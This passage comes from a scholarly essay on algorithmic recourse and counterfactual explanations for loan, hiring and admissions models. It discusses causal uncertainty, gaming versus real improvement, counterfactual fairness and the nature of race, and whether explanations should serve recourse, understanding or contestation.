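But a lender that does use a causal model may have the wrong one. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations, whatever data they have. Their proof uses two causal models that give identical results for every possible dataset and every randomised experiment. For the same person and the same action, one model implies that a third feature stays at zero and the other that it rises to its maximum. Data cannot show which model is correct because nobody can observe one person both taking an action and not taking it. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, note that causal research usually estimates averages over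 groups for this reason, whereas a counterfactual explanation is about one individual.

To test how much this matters, Karimi and colleagues simulated loan applicants with seven features, loosely based on the German data. They wrote the equations themselves, so they could check whether each recommendation would lead to approval. Every method received the correct diagram of which features affect which, but all except the first had to estimate the rest.

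| Source of the predicted effects | Approved by a linear model | Approved by a neural network | Approved by a random forest | Average cost under the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Straight lines fitted to the data | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| One set of curves fitted to the data | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| An average over many possible curves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
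| The average effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

With straight lines, about four in five recommendations failed under the linear model, although they required about as much change as the correct ones and an applicant could not have told from them that they would fail. The last two methods did much better, partly because they add a safety margin. They recommend an action only if its expected score clears the threshold by a chosen multiple of the score's standard deviation. A larger margin makes approval more likely but requires the person to change more. In this test, the two methods required 14% and 50% more change than recommendations from the true equations. Two engineers who agree about the uncertainty could still disagree about how much extra work an applicant should do to avoid a second refusal.

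### Acceptance and improvement

So far, a recommendation has counted as successful if the model approves the person afterwards. Shmueli and colleagues give the example of a rejected job applicant whom a model would have selected for interview if their CV had included Python and AI. The applicant could learn Python or just add the word to their CV without learning it, and either would change the feature in the same way.

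Researchers distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real quality that the model tries to predict. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) illustrates the difference with car insurance. Suppose defensive drivers tend to choose minivans, so an insurer's model predicts a lower risk for minivans. A reckless driver who buys one gets a better prediction but still drives recklessly. If many reckless drivers do this, minivans stop being a sign of careful driving, and a retrained model will no longer predict a lower risk for them.

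The insurer could make its model rely less on the type of car, but this may make the predictions less accurate. In a later paper, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, leave such features in the model and change the advice instead. Their program solves:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ γ

Y is the real result, such as whether a borrower repays, and equals 1 if that result is good. The model's decision no longer appears in the constraint. The designer chooses γ (gamma), the required probability of a good result. Only actions on the causes of Y can raise this probability, so the program would never recommend the minivan. For a hospital that screens visitors for Covid, the program could recommend vaccination but not cough drops, which only hide a symptom.

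The person still wants the model's approval, and König and colleagues prove that this usually follows. Suppose that after the action, the model's average score equals the probability of a good result. Let t be the score needed for approval and η (eta) the share of people approved. Approved people score at most 1 and the others at most t, so γ can be no larger than η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives:

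η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, the model approves at least 90% of the people who follow the advice. With γ at 0.75, the guarantee drops to 50%. An ordinary model that predicts as well as possible meets the condition on average for groups of similar people. This requires that no hidden factor affects several of the variables and that the new files resemble some in its training data.

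König and colleagues tested the method on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In one dataset, an employer predicts whether programmers have senior-level skill. Some features, such as a degree and experience, cause skill, while others, such as activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, are signs of it. Both nearest counterfactuals and the causal method that aims at approval recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as uploading more often. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience.

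In the three datasets where gaming was possible, hardly anyone who followed the approval-focused advice improved, while the improvement-focused method reliably helped people improve. Gaming was impossible in the fourth because every feature was a cause of the outcome. Even there, only about half of the people who followed the approval-focused causal advice improved, because it aimed for a predicted probability of just 50%.

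When the researchers replaced the original model with others of similar accuracy, the new models were unlikely to approve people who had followed the approval-focused advice, but the approval rate for people who had followed the improvement-focused advice hardly changed. This is a strong practical argument for the improvement-focused method, because lenders retrain their models regularly. But its advice was much more demanding. König and colleagues report an average cost of 4.3 for the individual version, compared with 1.3 for the approval-focused causal method and 1.8 for nearest counterfactuals. All these results assume correct causal knowledge, which the researchers had because they wrote the simulations.

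König and colleagues also make a moral argument. If a firm promises to approve people who game its model, it commits itself to wrong decisions, but without a promise, people may waste effort on changes that have no effect under the next model. I find this convincing for loans, because a borrower who cannot repay may be worse off if approved. It is less convincing when the model's decisions were unfair to begin with.

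### When is a change gaming?

Someone who calls a change gaming assumes that the feature should not have affected the decision. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call a feature descriptively relevant if changing it changes the decision, and normatively relevant if it should affect the decision. They mention a hiring tool that favoured applicants called Jared. Someone who changed their name to Jared would be gaming it. An African-American job-seeker who changes their name to get past a biased employer does the same kind of thing, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think this may be justified.

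In both cases, the name affects the decision but not the person's ability to do the job, so the causal diagram is the same. But one applicant gains an unfair advantage and the other escapes an unfair disadvantage. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs a view about how the employer should have treated each applicant.

Improvement-focused recourse would treat the two alike and never recommend a new name. It might instead recommend that the job-seeker get another qualification, which would make them work to offset a penalty they should never have received. König and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. They also suggest offering a separate kind of explanation to people who want to contest a decision.

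What counts as improvement also depends on the choice of Y. Suppose an employer defines good employees as those whom past managers rated highly, and those managers gave lower ratings to people with certain names. The name is then a cause of Y, so a program with a perfectly accurate causal model could recommend changing it and count the result as an improvement. If Y were the quality of the employee's work instead, the same change would be gaming. A lender that predicts profit instead of repayment might count a borrower paying more late fees as an improvement. König and colleagues list vaguely defined targets, with hiring as their example, among the open problems that affect any recourse method.

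Some disputes about gaming are purely factual, however. If minivans themselves lead to fewer or cheaper claims, buying one is an improvement even for a reckless driver. Two engineers who disagreed about whether minivans have this effect could look for evidence, and their views about fairness would not matter.

### What the model holds fixed

Causal modelling removes some guesswork. Whether a new job at $70,000 would get the imaginary applicant a loan is a factual question. It would not, so a method that recommends the job is wrong. But the designer still has to choose a cost function and, to build the causal model, must also decide what stays the same when somebody acts.

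Suppose the lender's records show that borrowers typically put half of any raise towards their debts within a year. If the designer includes this in the causal model, an applicant who stays in the job for a year needs a raise of only about $6,700, because they will also repay about $3,300. Their score is then 5.67 + 3 − 1.67 − 2 = 5. But an applicant who gets the same raise and sends the extra money to a parent scores 4.67, and the lender refuses them again. A designer who leaves repayment out would ask everyone for a $10,000 raise, which is more than most of them need. Two engineers could agree about what borrowers do on average and still disagree about whether it is worse to ask too little of some applicants or too much of most.

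The designer must also decide whether the usual influences on a feature continue after an action changes it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera discuss an applicant who raises their bank balance by borrowing from family. The program can fix the balance at its new value, so that the applicant's usual saving no longer adds to it, or add the borrowed money on top, so that the saving continues. They say that nothing inherent to a causal model determines the form an action takes, and they choose the second option because it would be unwise to recommend that someone abandon the habit of saving. That reason is sensible, but it is a view about how people should manage their money.

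These calculations also assume that other people stay the same. König and colleagues noted in 2021 that a threshold for access to something scarce may rise as more people improve. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who learns the grade average needed to study computer science and spends a year retaking classes to reach it. By then the university has raised the requirement because more students want to get in. The student really has improved, and a causal model of their grades could have predicted this perfectly, but they still don't get a place.

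## Can race or gender be varied in a counterfactual?

A causal model predicts what happens when a person acts. Nobody can act to change their race, but explanations and tests of fairness often involve claims about what would have happened if a person's race had been different. Kasirzadeh and Smart examine the claim that a university would have admitted an applicant called Nora if she had not been Latina.

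A program can easily test something close to this. If the model has a column for ethnicity, the program changes Nora's entry, keeps her other entries the same and runs the model again. If the output changes, the model uses that column, at least for a file like hers. But people normally take the sentence to mean that the university turned a woman away because she is Latina, and the test supports that claim of discrimination only with further assumptions.

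### Three scores for one counterfactual

Suppose Nora, who is Latina, has the imaginary loan applicant's file, which scores 3 when the lender requires 5. The lender's model has no column for ethnicity, so her file contains no ethnicity value to change. Suppose also that most Latino families in the city live in the penalised postcode because landlords elsewhere refused to rent to their grandparents. If Nora had not been Latina, she would probably have lived somewhere else and might have earned more.

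| What differs if Nora is not Latina | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Her ethnicity only | 5 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 3 | Refused |
| Her ethnicity and postcode | 5 + 2 − 2 − 0 = 5 | Approved |
| Her ethnicity and postcode, and she earns $10,000 more | 6 + 2 − 2 − 0 = 6 | Approved |

The first row follows a test that US courts have used. In a ruling quoted by Phenomenal World (2019), the test is whether an employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been equal.

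The other two rows are closer to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, such as ethnicity, and a is Nora's actual value. X is the rest of her file. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction she would get if a causal model set her ethnicity to a′ and recalculated whatever ethnicity affects. In words, given what Nora's file shows about her, each possible prediction must be as likely with the other ethnicity as with her own. (Kasirzadeh and Smart print a′ in place of the final a. That would compare Nora with other people who have the same file and a different ethnicity, which is the simple flip again.)

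In the law-school example of Kusner and colleagues, a program predicts students' first-year grades from their race, sex, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. In the causal model, race and sex can affect the earlier grades and the exam score, so changing a student's race or sex in a counterfactual may also change those results. The factors that the model treats as independent of race and sex stay fixed.

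The flip and counterfactual fairness can give opposite results. The lender's model doesn't use ethnicity, but it is counterfactually unfair to Nora if her ethnicity affected where she lives. Now suppose the lender adds a column for ethnicity and gives Latina applicants two extra points to offset the postcode penalty, which US credit law forbids. Nora scores 5 and gets the loan. Flipping her ethnicity alone takes her back to 3, so the model uses it. If her postcode changes too, she loses both the bonus and the penalty and still scores 5, so the model is counterfactually fair to her. Kusner and colleagues intended their method to allow such compensation for social bias.

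### What is race, if a program can change it?

Kasirzadeh and Smart object that nobody can say what would be different about Nora without first saying what race is. They describe three positions. On a biological account, races are natural groups whose members share inherited features such as skin colour. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, because nothing in nature corresponds to them. Social constructionists hold that races are real social categories created by history, law and unequal power, rather than natural groups.

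They then argue by elimination. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is socially constructed, they think the concept exists to fight injustice and arguably cannot be varied apart from that purpose. The remaining option is the biological account, which they reject as scientifically outdated. Counterfactual fairness therefore seems to depend on a biological account of race that few of its users would defend.

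The step about constructionism is the weakest. A concept can serve a political purpose and still refer to facts that could have been different, such as where a family was allowed to live. But Kohler-Hausmann (2019) describes a more serious difficulty that constructionism raises in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. To compare two people who are identical except for race, a researcher has to treat race as a label, such as skin colour, that can change while everything else about them stays the same. If race is partly a social position created by slavery, segregation and immigration law, changing only the label does not change the person's race, and changing the social position also changes much of what the researcher wanted to hold fixed.

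*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes the objection more precise. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that one cause-and-effect link can change while the others stay the same. The paper's example is a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and believe in papal infallibility. Under modularity, if every Catholic started attending a synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would still be the same thing and have the same other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such practices are part of what Catholicism is. They call this a constitutive relation, like that between water and the hydrogen and oxygen atoms that make it up but do not cause it.

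Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to Berkeley's graduate programmes, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in the 1970s. Within departments the gap vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better, because they had applied more often to competitive departments. Judea Pearl uses a causal diagram to separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through choice of department, and he treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the association between mathematics and men is part of what sex means in society, so anyone who holds the department fixed has already decided that this association is separate from sex.

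This doesn't show that every feature correlated with race or sex is part of it. Nora could move house and still be Latina. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann likewise say that papal infallibility may not be essential to Catholicism, and that their conclusion follows only if it is. So a designer can't use the objection to determine which row of Nora's table is correct, but it does show that choosing a row requires a view about what ethnicity is, which can't be determined from the data.

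The objection does not apply to changing only the recorded race, because a program can change one column in a file without changing the others, whatever race really is. Wachter and colleagues' program returned a different race for both Black students among its five published examples. This was good evidence that the network used race, but not evidence of how those students' lives would have gone if they had been white.

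### Can a cause be something nobody can change?

An older objection is that race cannot be a cause because no experimenter can assign it. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour replied in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, place them among scholars who think practical or ethical obstacles to an experiment don't affect whether something is a cause. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, also complains that the slogan became a dogma that kept researchers from calling race or sex a cause.

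The disagreement was narrower than it sounds. Glymour and Glymour's commentary responded to a paper by two epidemiologists, VanderWeele and Robinson, who replied in *Upon what to intervene?* They agreed with most of the commentary's points, thought its real target was Rubin and Holland, and said they had never denied that race and sex are causes. In *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) call the controversy something of a storm in a teacup for their field. They find it strange to deny that race can be a cause, but want more care with numerical claims, such as the claim that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean.

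Glymour and Glymour seem right that a cause need not be something an experimenter can change. Smoking causes cancer, even though no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke. But this does not refute Kohler-Hausmann's argument, because she says explicitly that she is not objecting to practical limits on manipulation. The dispute is over what it would mean for Nora not to be Latina, whereas it is clear what it would mean for a smoker not to have smoked.

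### Changing what the decision-maker sees

Another reply is that a test of discrimination needs to change only what the decision-maker believes about someone's race. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers chose the names using birth records and a survey. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but which respondents did not perceive that way.

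Kusner and colleagues also appeal to perceived race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree about what race is, so a researcher still has to say what an employer perceives. But the appeal to perceived race does weaken Kasirzadeh and Smart's argument by elimination, because a sceptic about race can use experiments that vary only what people perceive. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) give the example of an anthropologist who studies how people treat supposed witches. She can measure how villagers react to a pointed hat and a warty nose without believing in witches herself.

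Their own objection is that perceiving race changes how people understand the rest of a file. They describe a study in which prosecutors read that two people, one Black and one white, were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Prosecutors may find that location unremarkable for the Black person and surprising for the white one. They may also read "no earlier arrests" differently if they believe that Black people face a higher risk of arrest. Matching the files therefore gives the two people the same recorded details but makes them differ in what those details suggest to prosecutors.

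Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a gap in outcomes in such experiments counts as discrimination only if the decision-maker *ought* to treat people with matching files alike, not that the experiments are useless. Most people accept that employers should treat equally qualified applicants alike, which is why the résumé experiment is so persuasive. Equal treatment is more contentious for arrest records, because two engineers could agree that police stop Black people more often but disagree about whether one earlier arrest should count equally against everyone.

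The objection to matched files matters less for the imaginary lender than for a prosecutor, because a scoring rule that only adds up points doesn't use expectations about who lives where. A more complicated model may have learned to treat the same arrest record differently by race. Changing the race in a particular file would show whether the model does so in that case, but not how it should treat the record.

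### Two later defences of causal tests

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, says the résumé experiment changes a signal of race. The name matters only because employers take it as information about the applicant. Weinberger compares this with art. Society decides that an original painting is worth more than a perfect copy. Nobody can turn a copy into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a copy and see what buyers offer. Similarly, a test can measure an effect of race without reducing race to names or skin colour.

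Varying the signals of race or gender works when there are only a few of them, but it is harder when there are many. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This could suggest that Clinton's gender had not hurt her, but people judge a man's smile differently from a woman's, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. It is then hard to say which other gestures should have stayed the same. Weinberger accepts that at some point the question of gender's effect loses a clear causal meaning.

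Weinberger also warns against giving up causal claims altogether. If nobody could separate a change in race from a change in everything else about a person, the law could not distinguish rejecting an applicant because of race from rejecting them out of simple dislike. This is a strong reason to keep the tests, at least for narrow questions about one decision.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reply to the modularity objection with the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it pecked because the object is red or because it is crimson. But being red does not cause the object to be crimson, so the two descriptions belong in separate models at different levels of detail. Mossé and colleagues likewise treat race as a summary of more specific facts such as ancestry, appearance,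 name and schooling. Changing race then means changing some of those facts, so a constructionist can still call race a cause.

The method works well only if every way of making the change has about the same effect. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may affect callbacks differently from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. In Nora's case, a different postcode adds two points and a different surname adds none. Somebody must therefore decide how to combine these results to get a single number for the effect of her ethnicity. Mossé and colleagues say that this decision depends partly on a view of what makes discrimination wrong.

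In 2020, the US Supreme Court had to choose between two comparisons in the case of a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and concluded that the employer had discriminated by sex. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both counterfactuals can be true, and no further fact about the employer would show which comparison the law should use.

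Mossé and colleagues also separate two questions that critics and defenders often confuse: whether Nora would get the loan if she were not Latina, and whether she would get it if being Latina had a different place in society, for example if landlords had never confined Latino families to one part of the city. In the second case, she is still Latina but lives elsewhere and scores 5. A critic of segregation may care more about the second question, while an employee suing over one dismissal usually needs the first.

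### Ten questions for the designer

Kasirzadeh and Smart give designers a table of questions to answer before using one of these counterfactuals, but do not propose banning them. The table is shortened here and applied to Nora.

| Assumption | Question |
|---|---|
| Ontological perspective | What is race? |
| Ontological choice | Which account of race does the designer adopt, and why? |
| Ontological knowledge | Whom does the designer consult about it? |
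| Semantic choice | Does the method use similar possible worlds or a causal model, and why? |
| Evaluation reliability | Would the other method change the answer about Nora? |
| Similarity choice | What does the designer sacrifice by keeping everything but race the same? |
| Comparison criteria | Are the criteria for comparing worlds socially warranted? |
| Idealisation | What is lost when race becomes a variable? |
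| Context | How does race work in this setting, and does that conflict with changing it? |
| Ethical and social harm | Could the chosen account of race set back efforts against racial injustice? |

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a later paper by the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, defends causal models on similar grounds, because they make the assumptions behind ideas of fairness explicit. Both sides therefore agree that these assumptions should be disclosed, but they disagree about how often the counterfactuals make sense.

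The table would improve the report on Nora's loan. A lender that says only "ethnicity made no difference" could mean that its model has no ethnicity column, which is true, or that Nora would still have been refused if she had grown up in a different part of the city, which is probably false. To answer the questions about similarity and context, the lender would have to say which it meant.

But two designers could answer all ten questions honestly and still disagree. One might hold the postcode fixed because the lender did not cause segregation, and report that Nora's ethnicity made no difference. The other might let it change because segregation is part of what being Latina means in that city, and report that Nora would have got the loan if she were not Latina. The table has no rule for choosing between them or for deciding who should choose. The question about reliability comes closest to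 a test, since a designer can run both methods and see whether the answer changes, but the table gives no guidance on what to do if it does.

Kasirzadeh and Smart hope that computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists will use the answers to decide together whether a counterfactual is appropriate. A designer could well drop a counterfactual because of some of the answers, especially those about harm. But the table is only a means of disclosure, and its readers have to make any decision.

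## Should an explanation say how to change a decision or why it was made?

Designers often leave race, gender and age out of explanations because nobody can change them on request. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh show what an applicant can lose as a result. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more.

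Age weighed most in this decision, and a different age is also the nearest change that would have reversed it. The statement about age therefore explains the refusal, but the applicant can't act on it. The statement about debt and income tells them what they could change, but if they read only that, they will conclude that the bank refused them because of their finances.

A program that treats age as immutable can never return the first statement. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, advises limiting recommendations to features that people control. That is sensible for recommendations, but if a bank sends the result as its explanation, the explanation will leave out any effect age had on the decision. If the designer ruled out moving house, the imaginary lender's postcode penalty would likewise disappear from its letters.

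Barocas and colleagues had already warned that counterfactual explanations may conceal a decision's dependence on an immutable characteristic such as race, because they focus on whatever is easiest to change. Worse, people may come to believe that they controlled the outcome. To justify a refusal, a lender may need to highlight the features that are hardest to change. Barocas and colleagues trace the two approaches to different ideas of autonomy. One is that people need information so that they can act, and the other is that they deserve to know what counted against them, whether or not they can change it.

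Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use "recourse-first" for the view that actionable explanations are ethically preferable. They instead defend "understanding-first", the view that explanations should above all help people understand the decision.

### The case for recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano start from how people plan. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal upsets the whole plan, and the person can only make a new one if they know what would get a better decision. The consequences can spread quickly. In a New Jersey study they cite, 42% of people whose driving licences the state had suspended lost their jobs, and 45% of those who did could not find another.

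They then borrow an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that some goods are valuable because they reliably provide a benefit across many possible situations. A friend, unlike a fair-weather friend, would stay on your side if your luck changed. An honest person would tell you the truth even if a lie suited them better. Institutions can have such qualities too. A fail-safe nuclear reactor protects people from radiation even when something breaks.

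Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse is a good that lets people reverse harmful decisions across the many situations in which they might face one. They distinguish reversing a single decision from being able to reverse decisions generally, and knowing it. Someone who has this ability and knows it benefits before any refusal happens, because they can start a training course or move for a job without fearing that one bad decision will ruin everything. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore connect recourse with trust as well as planning.

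Pettit's account is based on consequences, so Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add a separate argument for readers who put human dignity first. In the Kantian tradition, dignity rests on people's capacity to choose their own goals and direct their own lives. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that respecting dignity means treating people as able to plan their future, and Lon Fuller held that people should be able to understand the constraints placed on them. Telling someone how to get a different result is a clear way to treat them as able to plan and to help them understand those constraints.

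They also answer the objection that recourse distracts from the insecurity that makes a refusal so damaging. They say society can work on both problems, and that people with money or connections already have recourse. A wealthy driver, for example, can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket. The practical question is whether everyone else can have something similar.

These arguments strongly support letting people overturn bad decisions, but they give much weaker support for a bank sending advice instead of reasons. A single counterfactual gives one way to reverse one decision by one model, which is much less than a good that holds across many situations. A 65-year-old who knows that age weighed most can try a lender that ignores age, while one who has read only about debt may spend years paying it off. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that learning which possibilities are closed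 also helps people plan. Fuller's principle seems to favour reasons too, because an applicant who thinks that debt was the main obstacle has misunderstood the constraint.

### Treating recourse as a recommendation

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, propose calling recourse a recommendation instead of an explanation. An explanation should fill a gap in somebody's knowledge, while a recommendation picks a few suitable actions from a very long list, as a film service picks films. The advice about debt and income can be a good recommendation even though it leaves out the main reason for the refusal, and it misleads nobody if the bank presents it as advice.

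Sullivan and Verreault-Julien use the capability approach to explain what makes a recommendation good. The economist Amartya Sen developed this approach to judge how well people's lives are going. It considers what people do and are, such as cycling or being healthy, and their capabilities, which are what they have a real opportunity to do or be. Someone who could cycle to work but takes the bus still has the capability to cycle. People also differ in how well they can turn resources into capabilities. A person with depression may need more resources than someone else to reach the same level of motivation.

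By this standard, a recommendation gives a person recourse only if they have a real opportunity to follow it. A loan applicant must be free to get the loan, even if they decide that it isn't worth the trouble. A causal model is not enough to show this. A woman may be able to get another degree in the causal sense, yet not regard it as an option because her community would disapprove. Satisfying people's preferences is not enough either, since they may prefer things they cannot have, and the recommendation itself may change what they want.

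A lender seldom knows what each applicant can do, so Sullivan and Verreault-Julien want it to offer several recommendations that differ in ways that matter. Only 16 of the 60 recourse algorithms in a survey they cite required any diversity. Most methods measure diversity by the distance between counterfactuals, so they reintroduce any bias in the distance function. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest offering options that vary in how long they take and how many resources they need.

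A lender could give the imaginary applicant three options: a $20,000 raise, a $20,000 repayment, or $10,000 of each. These change the file in different ways, but none of them helps somebody who can't find more money. If the lender replaces the third option with a two-year wait, the applicant has one that requires time instead. The initial search has to find such an option, because a program that diversifies the list afterwards can choose only from the options already found. A very long list may leave people unable to choose, so user studies should determine how many options to offer.

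The capability approach gives designers a better way to choose recommendations than picking the nearest file, but someone still has to judge which recommendation is best. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest favouring recommendations that would most expand what people can do, which may be those that improve income, education or health. A lender following this advice would recommend a raise to the imaginary applicant even if waiting were easier. The raise might well do the applicant more good, but the lender would be deciding what is good for them.

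The approach also allows gaming, since an applicant who games the model gets the loan they wanted. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien accept this and say that any reasons against gaming must come from outside the user's interests. They would presumably accept advising German applicants to get a telephone. The improvement-focused methods of König and colleagues would recommend this only if getting a telephone made people more likely to repay.

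### Finding the core of a decision

Understanding-first explanations require a way to distinguish the main reasons from the minor ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh say that understanding something means being able to answer "what if" questions about it and grasping the core of what it depends on. The core of the explanation for an apple's fall is that the stem weakens as the apple ripens and the Earth pulls the apple down, while the moon's gravity only slightly affects when it falls. Similarly, they regard age as the core of the 65-year-old's refusal and the change in debt and income as peripheral.

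This approach can allow impossible changes. If the model learned from data in a way that lets age fall while everything else stays the same, an explanation of the model may do so too. The law student with a grade-point average of 4.4 would be a poor guide to action, but the example could still be a valid description of the network.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention several ways to find the core but don't choose one. The table applies some of them to the imaginary applicant. It also applies the two comparisons from US credit law, because Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe the core as the principal reasons for a decision. The table gives moving house a scale of 1.

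| Way of finding the core | Core of the imaginary applicant's refusal |
|---|---|
| Nearest change, with the factory town's data | Years in the job |
| Nearest change, with the city's data | Income |
| Fewest features changed | Four-way tie between income, years in the job, debt and postcode |
| Largest shortfall against applicants who barely passed | Postcode |
| Largest shortfall against all applicants | Income |

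Another suggestion is to use causal interventions on the model, which means changing one input while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the decision changes. All four features pass that test, so each of them made a difference, but the test doesn't rank them.

They also suggest looking for features that matter across many decision subjects, arguing that a stable feature is more likely to belong to the core. This could bring back the problem they set out to solve. In the pool of applicants used earlier, the average postcode penalty was only 0.3 points because just 15% of applicants lived in the penalised area. Moving house could not add any points for the other 85%. A method that averaged over everybody would probably treat postcode as peripheral, even in a letter to someone who would have got the loan at another address. It could also treat age as peripheral at a bank with few older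 applicants.

Even in the 65-year-old's case, which change is nearest depends on the scale used for each feature. Suppose the applicant would have to be ten years younger, and the bank uses the city's median absolute deviations (MADs) of $25,000 for income and $16,000 for debt. The change in debt and income then has a distance of about 3.9. If the MAD of age is ten years, the change in age has a distance of 1 and is easily the nearest. But if the bank lends mostly to people around retirement, the MAD of age may be only two years, which gives the change in age a distance of 5. The change in debt and income is then nearer, although the model and the applicant are the same.

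Sullivan and Kasirzadeh know that closeness is contested and set the problem aside. They reply to the objection that other counterfactuals are also true reasons by saying that picking out the central one takes "a reasoned judgment about its relative importance". So their approach needs its own weighting, based on how much a feature affected the model's decision instead of how hard it is for a person to change. If a model gave age far more weight than everything else, every sensible method would probably identify it. The methods disagree in closer cases like the imaginary applicant's, where two engineers who accept every number in the table could still differ about whether a lender is obliged to tell someone that their address counted against them.

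They admit that they have not worked out how to build such explanations, and that counterfactual methods may turn out to be the wrong tool. But a designer who switched to feature attribution would face the problem of choosing a baseline instead of the problem of choosing a scale.

### Grounds for contesting a decision

Understanding the main reason for a decision may not be enough to challenge it. In their August 2026 paper, Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people the information they need to demand that an institution withdraw its decision about them. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not prove the decision wrong.

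They contrast this with recourse, where the focus is on the next decision and the last one is assumed to be sound, so the person and the institution can cooperate. Someone who contests a decision suspects it was wrong, and the institution may prefer that they find nothing and may choose its explanations accordingly.

Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to challenge the decision on grounds of race, even though a change of race is not the nearest counterfactual and even if race was not the primary reason. This is a serious problem for the understanding-first view, because an employer could honestly report the main reasons for its decision and leave out a minor but unlawful factor that would have changed the result.

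Finding every such factor requires testing combinations of features, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A non-white woman might still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but accepted if she were a white man. Testing race and gender separately would miss this discrimination. Three suspect features with one alternative value each give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

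People can also challenge a decision on grounds other than discrimination, and some of these depend on facts that the model isn't given. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but it would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is generally reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He can use the counterfactual to argue this only if he knows enough about diet and his illness to see why it is relevant.

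If the bank's records are wrong, a counterfactual helps only when it happens to mention the wrong entry. Huang and Grote point out that it is simpler to show people their records and ask them to check. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's partial remedy is a letter that lists the changes that lead to approval, invites applicants to appeal if their file should already show those changes, and otherwise gives them a deadline for making them. This would work for an applicant whose debt the lender had recorded wrongly, but not if the letter advised them to wait two years without mentioning debt.

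Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with a case worker to help them choose. The imaginary applicant could then ask about their postcode without waiting for a program to select it. The limit protects private data and makes the model harder to copy, but someone may run out of questions before finding the right one. Huang and Grote accept that case workers cost money and leave open how much is reasonable to spend.

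### Goals and outcomes

Advice about a decision usually assumes that the person should want the result. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that recourse starts only after somebody has fixed the target, such as a loan, a job or a place at university, and so skips the question of how that target came to seem worth pursuing. Ji describes a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the training look valuable, while AI is also reducing the number of simple programming tasks for beginners. A recourse program could show this student which grades to improve, but not whether the degree is still a good idea.

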